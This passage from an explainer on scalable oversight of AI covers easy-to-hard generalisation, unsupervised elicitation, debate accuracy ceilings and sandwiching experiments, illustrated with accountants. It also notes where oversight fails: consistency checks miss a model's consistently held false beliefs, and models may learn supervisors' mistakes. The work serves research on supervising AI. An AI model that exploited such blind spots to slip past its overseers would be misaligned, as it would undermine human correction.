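A developer can also avoid bad labels by having people label problems they can solve, then using the trained model on harder ones, an approach called easy-to-hard generalisation. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They point out that labels for hard questions tend to be more expensive and less accurate, so buying easy labels can be better even for a developer who cares only about hard questions.

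Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics test, then used them to select or reward solutions to problems from the harder levels. This improved the policy's results without any human labels for the hard problems.

If this carried over to professional work, it would save a lot of money. The earlier estimates were $10 for an everyday label and about $3,000 for an expert one, so everyday labels would be worth buying even if each improved the model only a hundredth as much. But harder problems sometimes require a different rule as well as more steps. A model trained on ordinary tax returns might learn to apply the general rule carefully and still miss an exception that appears only in international mergers.

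### Training without human labels

Some researchers have removed human labels altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model labels a set of examples itself. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. For instance, if the model has learned what a correct proof looks like, labelling the correct proofs "true" and the others "false" should make each label easy to predict from the rest.

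The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as a version trained on production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, the two areas where answers are most clearly right or wrong. The result is impressive for a method with no annotation cost, but the average overstates the case for dropping human checks on correctness.

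Checking a model's answers for consistency also can't reveal a false belief that the model holds consistently. AI judges that share the model's errors have the same weakness, but a consistency check lacks a second model that might disagree.

### No answer key above expert level

Every result above depends on somebody knowing the correct answers. Wen and colleagues could count the wrong answers that evaluators accepted only because other people had read the stories without time pressure. Burns and colleagues needed correct labels to measure the strong ceiling. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this dependence makes such methods hard to verify, because they are by definition meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

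Measured gains can depend on the ceiling, the highest accuracy researchers assume is achievable. In Khan and colleagues' trial, debate raised human accuracy from 60% to 88%. Earlier readers who had the story scored 89% on questions of this kind, and with that as the ceiling, debate closed 97% of the gap between 60% and the ceiling. But the trial used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so a ceiling of 100% is also defensible, and it lowers the figure to 70%. For problems that no expert can solve, researchers have no such scores from which to set a ceiling.

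Tests on problems that experts have already solved may also overstate how well the methods work. A pretrained model has read the experts' explanations of those problems, so a weak supervisor may only have to draw out what the model has already learned. Nobody has written such explanations for problems beyond human experts. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They add that future models may become very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make it easier for the models to learn those mistakes along with the task.

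There is some evidence that help becomes less effective as the gap in ability between the supervisor and the model widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues used four games where a weaker model had to supervise a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger model improved.

In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers study people who are less capable than the model and have more capable people check their work. The non-experts try to reach correct judgements with the model's help, and the experts only mark the results at the end. If the non-experts do as well as the experts would have, the method has closed the measurable gap between the two groups.

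*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple version run at Anthropic. People answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it, so they must have caught some of its mistakes and learned from some of its correct answers. The researchers used questions with fixed answers instead of a panel of experts, which made the experiment cheaper but limited it to problems someone had already solved.

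A developer could run a fuller version with accountants. Junior accountants like those in Mercor's study would judge a model's work with help from critiques or debates, and senior accountants would mark a sample of their verdicts. This would cost far less than having the seniors label everything. If the juniors' verdicts matched the seniors', the developer could reasonably use juniors for similar work. The developer would need someone even better to check whether the same help lets senior accountants judge a model that is better than they are.
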